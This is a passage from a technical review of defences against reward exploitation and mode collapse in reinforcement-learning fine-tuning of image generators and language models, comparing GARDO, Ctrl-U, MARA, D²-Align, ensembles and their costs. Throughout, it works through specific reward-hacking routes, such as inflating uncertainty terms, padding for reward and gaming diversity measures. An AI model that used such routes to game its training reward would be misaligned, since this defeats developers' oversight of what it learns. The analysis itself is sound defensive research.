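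In He and colleagues' unpenalised runs, removing the standard deviation raised HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91 on GenEval and from 8.11 to 8.32 on text rendering, recovering only 6% and 13% of the lost HPSv3, respectively. Diversity rose slightly on GenEval and from 18.15 to 19.37 on text rendering. The task score fell by 0.01 in both cases.

One would expect a small benefit with these rewards. In the language-model experiments of *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved both quality and variety when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise. GenEval and OCR scores are closer to the second case, so the benefit for images might also be larger with a learned preference reward.

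The ordinary-penalty run did not divide by the standard deviation, but GARDO's published pseudocode does. The two may therefore differ in more than the penalty and the diversity term, which complicates the comparison.

The division keeps updates at a reasonable size whatever the scale of the reward. *GDPO* (2026) tested removing it while training a small language model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for the right format. The model used the correct format in 76% of its answers with the usual division and in none without it, although accuracy was nearly the same.

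Sun and colleagues keep advantages at a stable scale by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. They also raise each difference from the group's mean to a power above 1. With a power of 2, a difference ten times as large counts a hundred times as much.

FLUX.1-dev was trained on HPS and CLIP, with GenEval as a held-out test. The model scored 0.66 on GenEval before this training, 0.54 after standard training and 0.67 after training with the proposed method. On a broader benchmark with long prompts, the proposed method scored 68.3, which was better than standard training at 65.7 but below the original model at 69.2. The power rule also assumes that large differences in reward are trustworthy. If one picture's reward stands out because of a serious flaw in the reward model, the rule increases that picture's influence.

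### Ctrl-U: giving uncertain rewards less weight

*Ctrl-U* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) estimates uncertainty with a single reward model, for generators that follow a map as well as a text prompt. The map might label regions such as "bed" and "wall", trace the picture's edges or give the depth of every point. An earlier method, ControlNet++, uses a second network as the reward model. It runs this network on the generated picture to extract the same kind of map, and trains the generator to reduce the mismatch with the input map. The network makes mistakes on generated pictures even when their layout is correct.

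Ctrl-U looks for these mistakes by checking whether the network gives consistent answers:

1. Add two slightly different levels of noise to the same training picture, and let the generator clean up each version in one step.
2. Extract a map from each of the two results.
3. Measure their disagreement, $U$, at every pixel. For regions this is a KL divergence between the predicted labels, and for edges and depth it is the absolute difference.
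4. Replace the mismatch loss $L$ at that pixel with

$$L_u = L\,e^{-U} + \lambda U$$

A disagreement of 0.69 halves the weight of the mismatch. Because each pixel has its own weight, the generator can learn from a clearly recognised bed while an ambiguous cushion in the same picture has little effect.

The second term is necessary because the generator can influence $U$. For a fixed mismatch, the loss is lowest at $U = \ln(L/\lambda)$ whenever $L$ is above λ. With λ at 1 and a mismatch of 2, a disagreement $U$ of 0.69 would reduce the loss from 2 to 1.69, so the generator can lower its loss by confusing the reward model instead of correcting the picture. A smaller λ makes this reduction larger. Zhang and colleagues found that low values led to excessive uncertainty everywhere. At λ = 0.05, the generated regions overlapped with the requested ones by 43.1%, compared with 46.5% at λ = 1.

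Disagreement between the reward model's outputs for two similar pictures shows how sensitive the model is to small changes. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* attributes exploitation to a related sensitivity in the gradients used to guide the generator's changes to each picture. But if the reward model makes the same mistake on both pictures, such as taking the bed for a sofa, $U$ is close to zero and the error keeps its full weight.

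The table compares Ctrl-U with ControlNet++. FID measures how far the features of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Map and dataset | Measure of match | ControlNet++ | Ctrl-U | FID, ControlNet++ | FID, Ctrl-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions, ADE20K | Overlap, % | 43.64 | 46.49 | 29.49 | 28.61 |
| Regions, COCO-Stuff | Overlap, % | 34.56 | 49.91 | 19.29 | 15.79 |
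| Soft edges | Similarity | 0.810 | 0.840 | 15.01 | 11.59 |
| Line drawings | Similarity | 0.840 | 0.849 | 13.88 | 11.99 |
| Depth | Error (lower is better) | 28.32 | 25.86 | 16.66 | 15.48 |

The results for regions and depth are more convincing than those for edges and line drawings, because a different and stronger network measured the match. For edges and line drawings, the same network supplied both the reward and the test. FID was better in every row, which suggests that the closer match did not reduce realism.

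The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty weights. Ctrl-U generates two pictures per training example and rewards agreement between them, which could improve the results on its own. A fairer baseline would keep both pictures and give every pixel the same weight. Zhang and colleagues compare training with and without uncertainty only through example pictures.

Uncertainty weighting also did not remove the conflict between following the map and producing a realistic picture. Ctrl-U normally applies the reward only when the added noise is below level 400. Raising the limit to 700 increased the overlap on ADE20K from 46.5% to 50.1%, but FID rose from 28.6 to 34.2, a worse score than that of ControlNet++.

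Twenty people also ranked the pictures. They ranked Ctrl-U first for match to the map in 72.5% of cases and ControlNet++ first in 7.5%. For image quality, the figures were 56.2% and 10.0%. The percentages for the five methods add up to more than 100, perhaps because participants could rank several first. Ctrl-U's lead is still large, and it is some of the only human evidence that an uncertainty-aware reward can improve image quality as well as control.

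## Tests of diversity objectives on text, molecules and images

The most useful tests of diversity objectives measure variety and also check quality with a held-out judge. Otherwise, a rise in variety may only mean that the generator is exploiting its reward in more ways. *SAGE* (2026), a study of language models trained on problems with checkable answers, reviews attempts to widen a policy's range of answers by weakening or replacing the KL penalty. It concludes that these attempts often lead to reward hacking or to fewer correct first attempts.

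### Mode-anchored rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues kept the KL penalty and changed the rewards so that all good outputs become equally likely at the optimum. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), needs a threshold τ for what counts as good. In each batch it picks an anchor $z$, the output with the highest reference probability among those that score at least τ. Every output $y$ at or above the threshold then gets the reward

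$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

and outputs below it keep their own. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\bar r(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $y$, so MARA gives every output above the threshold the same probability, regardless of differences in quality. In the earlier example with two modes, A had a reward of 0.75 and B a reward of 1.0, and the reference model favoured A by 6.7 to 1. With τ at 0.7 and β at 0.01, A becomes the anchor and B's reward drops to 0.75 + 0.01 × 1.9 = 0.769. The two modes are then equally likely, whereas the ordinary objective would almost always produce B.

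In the simplest test, the model chose between 1 and 2, and ordinary training nearly always settled on a single number. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and got the format right as reliably as before. The reward was always correct, which left nothing to exploit, so the result only concerns mode collapse.

For the creative-writing test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 real user prompts, scoring its answers with a learned reward model of 4 billion parameters. They then used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to score answers to separate prompts. The main baseline was RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the other answers to the same prompt. The last column gives an estimate of how many of ten answers to a prompt are different in kind.

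| Training | Training reward | Held-out reward | Word variety | Semantic variety | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.166 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.317 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.280 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.451 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.604 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

RLOO raised the training reward by 4.6 points but the held-out reward by only 0.11, which is within the margin of error. The forward-KL version of MARA had a slightly lower training reward than RLOO but a held-out reward 0.32 higher, as one would expect if MARA reduced exploitation. The 0.32 difference is about twice its standard error, so it could still be partly luck, and the reverse-KL version's lead of 0.17 is well within the range of chance. Both reward models also belong to the Skywork series, so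 they may share some biases.

Greater variety probably did not cause the improvement. The forward-KL version produced more distinct answers, but its semantic variety (the average distance between the meanings of two answers) was 0.193, almost the same as RLOO's 0.192 and below the 0.220 measured before training. A simpler explanation is that MARA gives nearly the same reward to every answer above the threshold, so raising an already high score increases the reward less. Replacing all rewards above the threshold with $r(z)$, and leaving out the term for reference probability, would test this.

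The proof of equal probabilities also doesn't cover the version that did best, which used a forward KL penalty. Under that penalty, the adjusted reward does not make all good outputs equally likely, but an alternative form of the algorithm would, because it replaces each good output's reference probability as well as its reward. In a toy simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues found that MARA covered the good outputs evenly under both penalties.

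A policy that made every acceptable text equally likely would almost always write a long one, because there are vastly more acceptable answers of 500 words than of 50. The formula favours long texts because they have low reference probabilities. Suppose each token has a log-probability of −0.5 on average. An acceptable answer of 500 tokens then gets 200β more reward than an anchor of 100 tokens. With β at 0.01, that is 2 points, which is substantial given that RLOO gained 4.6 points over its whole training. Since reward models tend to overrate padding, the held-out judge might not penalise the extra length.

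MARA spreads probability evenly over all outputs above its reward threshold, including exploits. Suppose a thousand answers are possible and ten of them are exploits that outscore all the others. Plain maximisation would produce an exploit every time. If the threshold admits the top hundred answers, MARA would produce one 10% of the time, which is less often but still ten times their share of all answers. A stricter threshold that admits only the top twenty would raise the figure to 50%.

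In the creative-writing test, the threshold was an upper percentile of the rewards in each new batch, so it rose as the policy improved. This weakens the protection, because once exploits make up 10% of the policy's answers, they can fill the top tenth of the next batch and push the good answers below the threshold. A fixed threshold would avoid this, but it requires knowing in advance what score is good enough.

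The molecule test had no held-out judge. GX-Chen and colleagues applied MARA to REINVENT, a standard algorithm for chemical language models, which write molecules as strings of text. The reward combined a simulated measure of how well each molecule binds to a protein, an estimate of its drug-likeness, and two pass-or-fail tests, one of which checked whether software could find a way to synthesise the molecule. They counted the different high-reward molecules found in 10,000 evaluations. In their main results, MARA raised the count by 4% to 12%. But when they doubled the weight that REINVENT gives the reward, MARA found fewer than REINVENT in three of four comparisons.

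Finding more distinct molecules also didn't always mean finding a wider range of structures. On one task, MARA found 6,834 molecules with a reward of at least 0.80, compared with REINVENT's 6,569. But a measure of how many of them are structurally far apart was 59 for MARA and 67 for REINVENT, a difference about the size of the measure's error. GX-Chen and colleagues' project page describes MARA as improving diversity "with no loss in quality". The creative-writing results support this on average, but the molecule results can't, because the tests used the training reward to judge which molecules were good.

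### Dividing rewards by frequency

Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling doesn't need a threshold. It divides each outcome's reward by how frequently that outcome occurs in a group of samples. If 12 of 16 answers are A and 4 are B, and both are correct with a reward of 1, each A gets 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B gets 1/0.25, or 4. The rewards for each outcome add up to 16, so A no longer gains by being more common. A lower limit on the frequency, ε, stops very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards.

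The main language-model test, HypoSpace, uses problems that each have many valid solutions, all of which are known. The model might have to propose every causal graph that fits a set of experiments, or every stack of blocks that matches a given view from above. The table shows the percentage of valid solutions that each trained model produced. FlowRL is an earlier method designed to match the distribution of rewards.

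| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Block structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean programs | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These gains are large, and they can't come from varied but invalid answers, because only valid solutions count. The figure for causal graphs may overstate the method's typical performance, because it is the best of 15 combinations of group size and ε that Sinha and colleagues tried on this task. Even the worst combination, at 17.6%, did slightly better than GRPO. Performance did not improve steadily with larger groups. With ε at 0.2, it was 43.9% for groups of 16, 25.6% for groups of 32 and 42.2% for groups of 64.

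Sinha and colleagues' apparent gains over REINVENT are even larger on the two molecule tasks that GX-Chen and colleagues used, but much of the difference may come from a weak baseline. On one task, the number of molecules with a reward of at least 0.85 rose from 418 to 1,580, but REINVENT had found 1,614 in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments with the same number of evaluations. On the other task, Sinha and colleagues' REINVENT found about one molecule above 0.80 in 5,000 evaluations, while GX-Chen and colleagues' version found a hundred in about 1,400. The two set-ups evidently differed. The molecules were again evaluated only with the training reward.

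Inverse probability scaling makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward once its updates balance. Pictures with rewards of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.20 would appear 46%, 45% and 9% of the time. This mixture is sensible when poor outcomes are few or get no reward, but numerous poor outcomes with small rewards can together receive most of the probability. If two good outcomes each had a reward of 1 and a thousand poor ones each had a reward of 0.01, the good ones would together receive only 17% of the probability. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that added diversity can preserve low-quality modes if the reward doesn't penalise them enough.

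Making probabilities proportional to reward also requires a reward scale with a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Adding 10 to all three pictures' rewards would raise the worst picture's probability from 9% to 32%.

A more basic difficulty with open-ended text is deciding when two answers are the same outcome. If all 16 answers in a group are treated as different outcomes because their wording differs, each has a frequency of 1/16 and the method multiplies every reward by the same number. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this factor, so training proceeds as it would without the method. Inverse probability scaling preserves variety only among the outcomes that someone has defined. In the grid experiment, where the outcomes were two end points, the policy reached both about equally often but used only a few of the available paths.

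### Correcting the image reward

If the reward model's own biases cause the narrow style of tuned image generators, correcting the reward should restore variety. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested this idea in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. Their reward model, HPS-v2.1, overrates smooth, glossy pictures. It works by turning the prompt and the picture into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measuring how closely they point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy picture. Their method, directional decoupling alignment (D²-Align), replaces such hand-picked words with a learned vector $b$:

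1. Keep the generator fixed. Add $b$ to the prompt's embedding $e$ to get $e_+$, and subtract it to get $e_-$, rescaling both to length 1.
2. Score pictures against $\tilde e = e_- + 1.5\,(e_+ - e_-)$ instead of $e$.
3. Over 3,000 steps, adjust $b$ so that the fixed generator's own pictures score as highly as possible.
4. Freeze $b$ and train the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps.

Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench to measure the loss of variety. Its 3,200 prompts specify faces, artistic styles, arrangements of objects, and levels of brightness, contrast and colour. One measure compares the faces in different portraits, and another estimates how much of the range of real paintings the generator covers. A third checks whether objects appear in different places when the same prompt is repeated. The fourth adds up the variation in brightness, contrast and saturation. Apart from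 the test of object positions, the benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a generator still responds to different requests.

The experiments tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1. DanceGRPO, like Flow-GRPO, adapts GRPO to image generators. Both trained for 300 steps, while D²-Align and another method, SRPO, trained for only 20.

| Training | HPS-v2.1 (training reward) | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | GenEval | Style coverage | Tonal variety |
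|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 6.42 | 1.67 | 0.663 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 6.07 | 1.66 | 0.522 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 5.89 | 1.70 | 0.517 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 6.61 | 1.53 | 0.623 | 0.234 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 6.45 | 1.77 | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with vector $b$ | 0.319 | 6.35 | 1.68 | 0.641 | 0.205 | 0.437 |

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO had the highest training rewards but low scores for beauty, accuracy and variety, a sign of both exploitation and collapse. D²-Align improved on the untuned generator in six of seven held-out measures of quality (all but GenEval) and in all four measures of variety. Human judgements agreed with these measures. Twenty evaluators compared pictures from the untuned generator and the four tuned ones for 100 prompts, and chose D²-Align's as the best overall 48.2% of the time (chance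 would be 20%). In a separate comparison of variety in artistic style, they chose D²-Align 37.3% of the time, the untuned generator 18.2% and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. Among the diversity studies, this is the clearest case of variety and independently judged quality rising together.

The comparison with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO exaggerates the effect of the correction, because those methods trained for 15 times as many steps as D²-Align and had more time to collapse. D²-Align beat SRPO, a fairer comparison, on all four measures of diversity and most measures of quality, but not on the aesthetic score.

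It is also unclear whether $b$ represents the reward model's bias, because the third step doesn't use human preferences or pictures that people found overrated. For a small $b$, the corrected embedding is roughly $e + 2b$, so the new score adds a bonus for pictures whose embeddings point in the direction of $b$. Training chooses $b$ to raise the scores of the original generator's pictures, so this bonus should favour pictures that resemble them. D²-Align may therefore work partly like a KL penalty, by keeping the generator near its starting point.

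The last row of the table fits this reading. When Chen and colleagues added the vector to DanceGRPO without changing its other settings, accuracy and variety recovered, but the gain in HPS-v2.1 shrank from 0.051 to 0.009. Most other scores were close to the untuned generator's. Comparing this run with ordinary DanceGRPO stopped at an HPS-v2.1 score of 0.319 would show whether the vector does more than keep the generator from changing.

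The proof that maximising any reward eventually narrows the outputs still applies to the corrected score, but 20 training steps leave that score well below its maximum.

### Protecting the early steps of a picture

A diffusion generator sets a picture's composition in the early, noisy steps and adds detail in the later ones. Jena and colleagues argue that an ordinary KL penalty is poorly targeted because it applies to every step. In the late steps, a strong penalty isn't needed to preserve variety, and it keeps the generator from learning the textures and styles people prefer. Their method, annealed importance guidance, combines the tuned generator with the original when making a picture, without changing the tuned generator. The original guides the early steps, and the tuned generator gradually takes over.

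The user can set the balance for each picture, whereas each KL weight requires a new training run. Each run took 32 hours of H100 GPU time, and the best KL weight was 10 for one version of Stable Diffusion and 0.1 for an older one. Scaling down the model weights that tuning added also avoids retraining. Jena and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, scaling them by $1/(1+\alpha)$ has the same effect as a penalty of strength α on changes to the model weights, so it also restrains all steps equally.

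Annealed importance guidance was tested on two versions of Stable Diffusion with two reward models, using more than 149,600 generated pictures for each combination. In a user study, it improved both variety and quality, but the comparison was with a generator that had been tuned without regularisation and had already collapsed. The method should help more when the reward model scores one pose or background highly, because the original generator can restore the alternatives. It should help less with oversaturated colour and glossy skin, which take shape in the later steps that the tuned generator still controls.

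Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea during training. To show how severe mode collapse could be, they first used Black and colleagues' training method to tune a generator of celebrity portraits on an aesthetic score. The average score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but the 1,000 portraits generated after tuning clustered tightly around the one that had scored highest before tuning, as the analysis of reward maximisation predicts.

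Their remedy, hierarchical reward fine-tuning, starts from a clean picture and adds noise up to some intermediate step. The generator finishes the picture from there several times. The reward trains only the steps after that point, so the picture's overall structure comes from the starting picture. Developers can fix the range of starting steps in advance, or the method can choose the step with the largest gain in reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting picture.

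Barceló and colleagues report that this preserves variety better than the original training method without lowering the average reward. They tested three rewards, one each for small compressed files, large compressed files and high aesthetic scores. File size does not measure how good a picture is, so equal reward on the compression tasks is not evidence of equal quality. Detailed artefacts could also survive, because the late steps are the ones the method still trains on the reward.

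### Rewarding measured variety

A more direct approach is to include in each output's reward a measure of how much it differs from the others. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* does this for text by multiplying a quality score by a diversity score. GX-Chen and colleagues explain that a separate model classifies answers by meaning, because every answer is worded differently.

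Multiplying an answer's quality score by its diversity score is safer than adding the two, because an answer with zero quality then gets no reward, however unusual it is. But multiplication can still favour poor answers. Suppose the diversity score is the share of the other answers in a group that say something different. Six of eight answers make the same good point and have a quality score of 10, one makes another good point and scores 9, and one is irrelevant and scores 3. The six similar answers each get 10 × 2/7, or 2.9, while the other good answer gets 9 and the irrelevant one gets 3. The irrelevant answer and the six similar ones all fall below the group's average of 3.6, so training would discourage the irrelevant answer slightly less than the common good one. If a poor answer's quality score is negative, a higher diversity score lowers its reward further.

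Diversity measures can also have errors that a policy could exploit. In the creative-writing test, the untrained model had the least varied wording of the five and the most varied meanings, so a policy might easily earn a bonus for unusual wording without saying anything new. DivGenBench's measure of layout has a similar weakness. It matches the objects in two pictures and divides their total overlap by the larger number of objects. Two pictures of three boats in identical positions have a layout variety of zero. If the generator mistakenly leaves two boats out of the second picture and changes nothing else, the variety rises to 0.67. Random changes in brightness would also raise the score for tonal variety. D²-Align did not train on these measures, so its training did not reward exploiting them, but training a generator with them as a bonus would.

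GARDO addresses this objection by giving credit for distance only to pictures that already score above average, so an unusual failure gains nothing. MARA addresses it by applying a threshold first. It uses no external diversity measure, which GX-Chen and colleagues present as an advantage, but it relies instead on low probability under the reference model, which a policy can achieve by padding. These safeguards also depend on the reward model to identify good outputs. They can deny a generator credit for bad outputs that the reward model scores low, but not for varied outputs that it overrates.

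A held-out reward model provides some protection, but its average score can hide a few bad outputs among many good ones. A better test would be to train a generator on one diversity measure, check its variety with another, and have people judge the most unusual outputs separately. The diversity bonus encourages those outputs most, and a reward model was probably trained on the fewest examples like them.

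## What the defences cost and where they are used

Paying people to judge a generator's strangest outputs is expensive, but the defences also use memory, computing time and developers' effort. They can lower reward too, because a policy that avoids every doubtful output will miss some good ones. The table shows what each method adds to training with one reward model and a KL penalty. The figures for ensembles assume five members.

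| Method | Extra weights | Extra passes per output | Extra training | Added loss terms | Main settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning ensemble | Four reward models | Four | Four fine-tuning runs | None | Number of members, λ |
| Pretraining ensemble | Four reward models | Four | Four pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Term that centres scores | Number of members, λ |
| Adapter ensemble | 1% to 5% of one model | Four | Five small adapters | Diversity term | Diversity weight, penalty weight |
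| Several heads | One small vector per head | None | Almost none | None | Number of heads |
| UMM-RM | None after merging | None | About one more run | None | Weight of the always-active expert, number of active experts |
| AdvPO | One feature matrix | None | One pass over the preference data | Worst-case penalty on the policy | *b*, reference answers |
| Typicality penalty for best-of-n | One smaller network | One | Training that network | Its prediction error | Penalty weight, choice of features |
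| UARM | A few more outputs | None | Calibration on unseen ratings | Quantile loss | Coverage, number of quantiles |
| GARDO | Two scorers, one feature extractor | Three | None | KL penalty on selected pictures only | β, share penalised, reset rules |
| Ctrl-U | None | A second picture and its map | None | Uncertainty term | λ, noise limit |
| MARA | None | None | None | None | τ, β |
| Inverse probability scaling | None | None | None | None | ε, group size, definition of an outcome |
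| D²-Align | One vector | None | 3,000 steps for the vector | None | Strength of the correction |

MARA and inverse probability scaling add the least computation because they only adjust scores and probabilities that training already computes. Most of the work in using them is choosing the settings.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter reward model

A reward model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at two bytes a weight, so five full copies take up 70 GB. That nearly fills an 80 GB GPU before the policy and reference model are loaded. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of four usually did about as well as ensembles of five, while ensembles of three did noticeably worse, so a developer could probably drop the fifth copy and save 14 GB.

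Adapters need far less memory. Zhai and colleagues report that the whole adapter ensemble adds 1.25% to the weights of a model this size, which is about 88 million weights, or 175 MB. Heads need even less. If the last layer produces 4,096 numbers for each output, a head has 4,096 weights, and five heads have about 20,000. AdvPO's feature matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries and takes up about 67 MB at four bytes an entry.

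Adapters save memory, but each one changes the calculation inside the network, so five scores still require five passes. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can become a serious bottleneck during PPO. Multiple heads share a single pass. Once the matrix has been inverted, AdvPO's uncertainty estimate takes about 17 million multiplications per answer, compared with roughly 3.5 trillion to run a 500-token answer through the reward model.

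### Why separate pretraining costs so much

The members of a fine-tuning ensemble start from the same pretrained model, whereas a pretraining ensemble repeats pretraining, the stage that needs the most computing, for every member. Suppose each member is fine-tuned with five passes over 46,000 comparisons, the number in Coste and colleagues' main experiments. Each comparison has two answers, so if a prompt and one answer together have 500 tokens, fine-tuning processes 230 million tokens per member. Pretraining on 2 trillion tokens processes about 8,700 times as many, and the computing required grows roughly in proportion.

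Coste and colleagues call fine-tuning several copies "relatively inexpensive" without giving a figure, and this calculation supports their claim. Eisenstein and colleagues could pretrain every ensemble member because their largest reward models had only 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning open models that different organisations have already pretrained would take less compute, although the resulting reward models would probably still share some errors.

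### Measured times and unmeasured claims

Fu and Xue provide the clearest measurements. They timed four kinds of reward model based on TinyLlama on the same GPU.

| Reward model | Training time | Time to score 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 1.0 hour | 382 ms |
| Mixture of experts before merging | 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| UMM-RM, after merging | 2.0 hours | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | 4.0 hours | 1,544 ms |

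At these speeds, one GPU would need 3.3 hours to score a million answers with the ordinary model or UMM-RM, and 13.4 hours with the ensemble. Running each ensemble member on its own GPU would shorten the wait but not reduce the total GPU time.

Other papers claim savings without measuring them. Ahmed and colleagues claim "tremendous savings in memory and time" from using several heads on one network. They give no times, but their training schedule supports the claim. The three separate reward models needed three epochs each to prevent exploitation, or nine passes through the comparisons in total, while the shared network needed only one.

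Pan and colleagues describe UARM's overhead as "negligible". This is plausible for computation, since the reward model only produces a few more numbers. The data overhead is larger, because UARM sets aside 20% of the rated training answers for calibration and needs graded ratings, which are harder to collect than choices between two answers.

Searching for high scores can take more compute than any of these defences. Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, or 42 minutes of GPU time per prompt, which is far too much for an ordinary chatbot reply. The worst exploitation under best-of-n therefore occurs at a scale that few products could support, whereas reinforcement learning does its search once, during training.

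### Extra networks for images and video

GARDO runs three extra networks on every picture: an aesthetic predictor, ImageReward and the DINOv3 feature extractor. He et al. call the computation added by the first two "negligible" and give no separate figure for DINOv3. A training step took about 49 seconds on eight A800 GPUs, so a run of 2,000 steps would take about 27 hours, or 218 GPU-hours. They don't report the time for a run without the extra networks, so these figures can't confirm the claim. The claim is believable for still pictures, because the generator runs ten times to make each one and again for the update.

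The pairwise comparison used in *Pref-GRPO* would take more computation. Ranking 24 pictures by comparing every pair takes 276 comparisons, while scoring each picture separately takes 24 passes.

He et al. name the reliance on auxiliary reward models as GARDO's main limitation and leave open whether the method can scale to video generators, which already need much more computing. The auxiliary models in their experiments evaluate still images. A five-second clip at 16 frames a second has 80 frames, so running all three networks on every frame would take 240 passes instead of three. Developers could check only a few frames, but they might miss faults in motion, such as a cup that vanishes when a hand passes in front of it.

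### Lost reward and slower learning

Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the lowest score from several reward models can hurt performance because it is conservative. Suppose a familiar answer has a true reward of 5.0 and an unusual one has 5.9. The models' errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the familiar answer and 1 for the unusual one. With five models, the lowest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true reward, which gives 4.77 for the familiar answer and 4.74 for the unusual one, so the rule slightly favours the worse answer. With three models, the averages are 4.83 and 5.05, and the rule favours the better answer. The number of models therefore in effect sets how cautious the rule is, although Coste and colleagues list its lack of settings as an advantage.

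Variance penalties have the same weakness. Zhai and colleagues found that their penalty improved the gold score but lowered the reward model's own score. They suggest the penalty discourages unfamiliar outputs, good or bad, and list excessive caution about good outputs as a limitation.

A KL penalty can slow learning because the policy moves further from a fixed reference model as it improves, until the penalty outweighs the reward. He et al. measured this effect with DiffusionNFT. After 400 steps, the GenEval score was 0.94 without a penalty and 0.72 with an ordinary penalty (β = 0.04). Tripling the training to 1,200 steps raised the penalised score to 0.90 but lowered HPSv3 from 11.51 to 10.04. In this case the penalty delayed some of the damage instead of preventing it. GARDO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in 400 steps.

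Adding the auxiliary scores to the reward was not a good substitute for GARDO. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a generator trained on 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward, with no KL penalty, improved in text accuracy much more slowly than one trained with GARDO.

### Tuning without the true reward

Researchers with a gold reward model can try several settings and keep the one with the highest true reward. Coste and colleagues chose the KL weight for their main PPO comparison by final performance, and used a λ of 0.5 for best-of-n because it worked best. They found that most reasonable values of λ worked well, but a developer without a gold model can't check whether this holds for a new reward model.

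When Fu and Xue varied the weight of the always-active expert in UMM-RM, 0.75 produced the highest peak gold score, while 0.5 produced the highest final gold score and 0.9 the lowest. A developer who saw only the proxy score might have mistaken the run with a weight of 0.1, which ended in exploitation, for a success.

Zhang and colleagues faced this problem when they trained AdvPO on human preferences. A large $b$ makes the policy too cautious, and a small one may leave the true reward outside the range the method considers. They tried values of 1, 5, 10 and 15 for $b^2$ and kept the one that stopped uncertainty from growing late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. This is sensible, but both checks rely on the reward model, so an exploit that scores highly and has familiar features would pass them. PPO took about two days on eight GPUs in their simulated tests,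 so trying four values at that speed would take about eight days.

They also found that subtracting a penalty can act like a lower learning rate because it shrinks the rewards, so they scaled the penalised rewards back up to their original size. Without such a correction, a penalty may seem to prevent exploitation when it has only slowed training.

Human evaluation does not rely on the reward model, but it takes many judgements to distinguish similar settings. Zhang and colleagues used 200 prompts for assistant replies. With 200 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so two settings whose true win rates differ by five points would be hard to tell apart. Halving the error would take 800 comparisons for each setting.

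GARDO has more settings than most methods, including the share of pictures penalised, the rule for changing that share, and two conditions for resetting the reference model. Trying every combination of three values for each of four settings would take 81 runs, or about 17,600 GPU-hours at the speed He and colleagues report. Developers would more likely copy the published values, which may not suit a different reward.

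### Other ways to spend the budget

An ensemble of five 7-billion-parameter reward models uses about as much memory and computing as a single 35-billion-parameter model. Coste and colleagues argue that ensembles are more practical because a larger reward model requires expensive pretraining, but this argument is weak if a suitable larger model already exists. They also found that ensembles helped at every model size they tried, though each ensemble had five times as many parameters as the single model it was compared with.

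Zhang and colleagues compared one 7-billion-parameter reward model with three 3-billion-parameter ones, which is closer to an equal budget. The single larger model did better, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Larger reward models can also slow the policy's training. Coste and colleagues ran PPO for 6,000 steps, twice the usual number, with their largest reward models because the policy improved more slowly.

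Collecting more human comparisons of the same kind reduces the same random errors that an ensemble does, but for small reward models the ensemble is much cheaper. If a GPU-hour costs $2 and a human comparison costs $1, training Fu and Xue's ensemble of four and scoring a million answers with it would cost about $26 more than doing the same with a single model, which is the price of about 26 comparisons. The ensemble's cost advantage shrinks as reward models grow.

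**Fresh labels during training.** New human judgements of the policy's outputs can reveal an exploit that every reward model in an ensemble scores highly, as long as the raters notice it. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed and left open whether ensembles would help as much if developers regularly retrained the models on fresh human data. An ensemble could still protect against exploitation between rounds of labelling. But developers shouldn't choose which outputs to label solely by how much the models' scores differ. They should also label some of the highest-scoring outputs, even when all the models give them similar scores.

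Of the three options, fresh labels are the best use of money against shared errors. An ensemble is probably better value against random errors in small reward models. None of these studies compared all the options at the same budget, so they don't show when a larger reward model becomes the better purchase.

### Use in deployed systems

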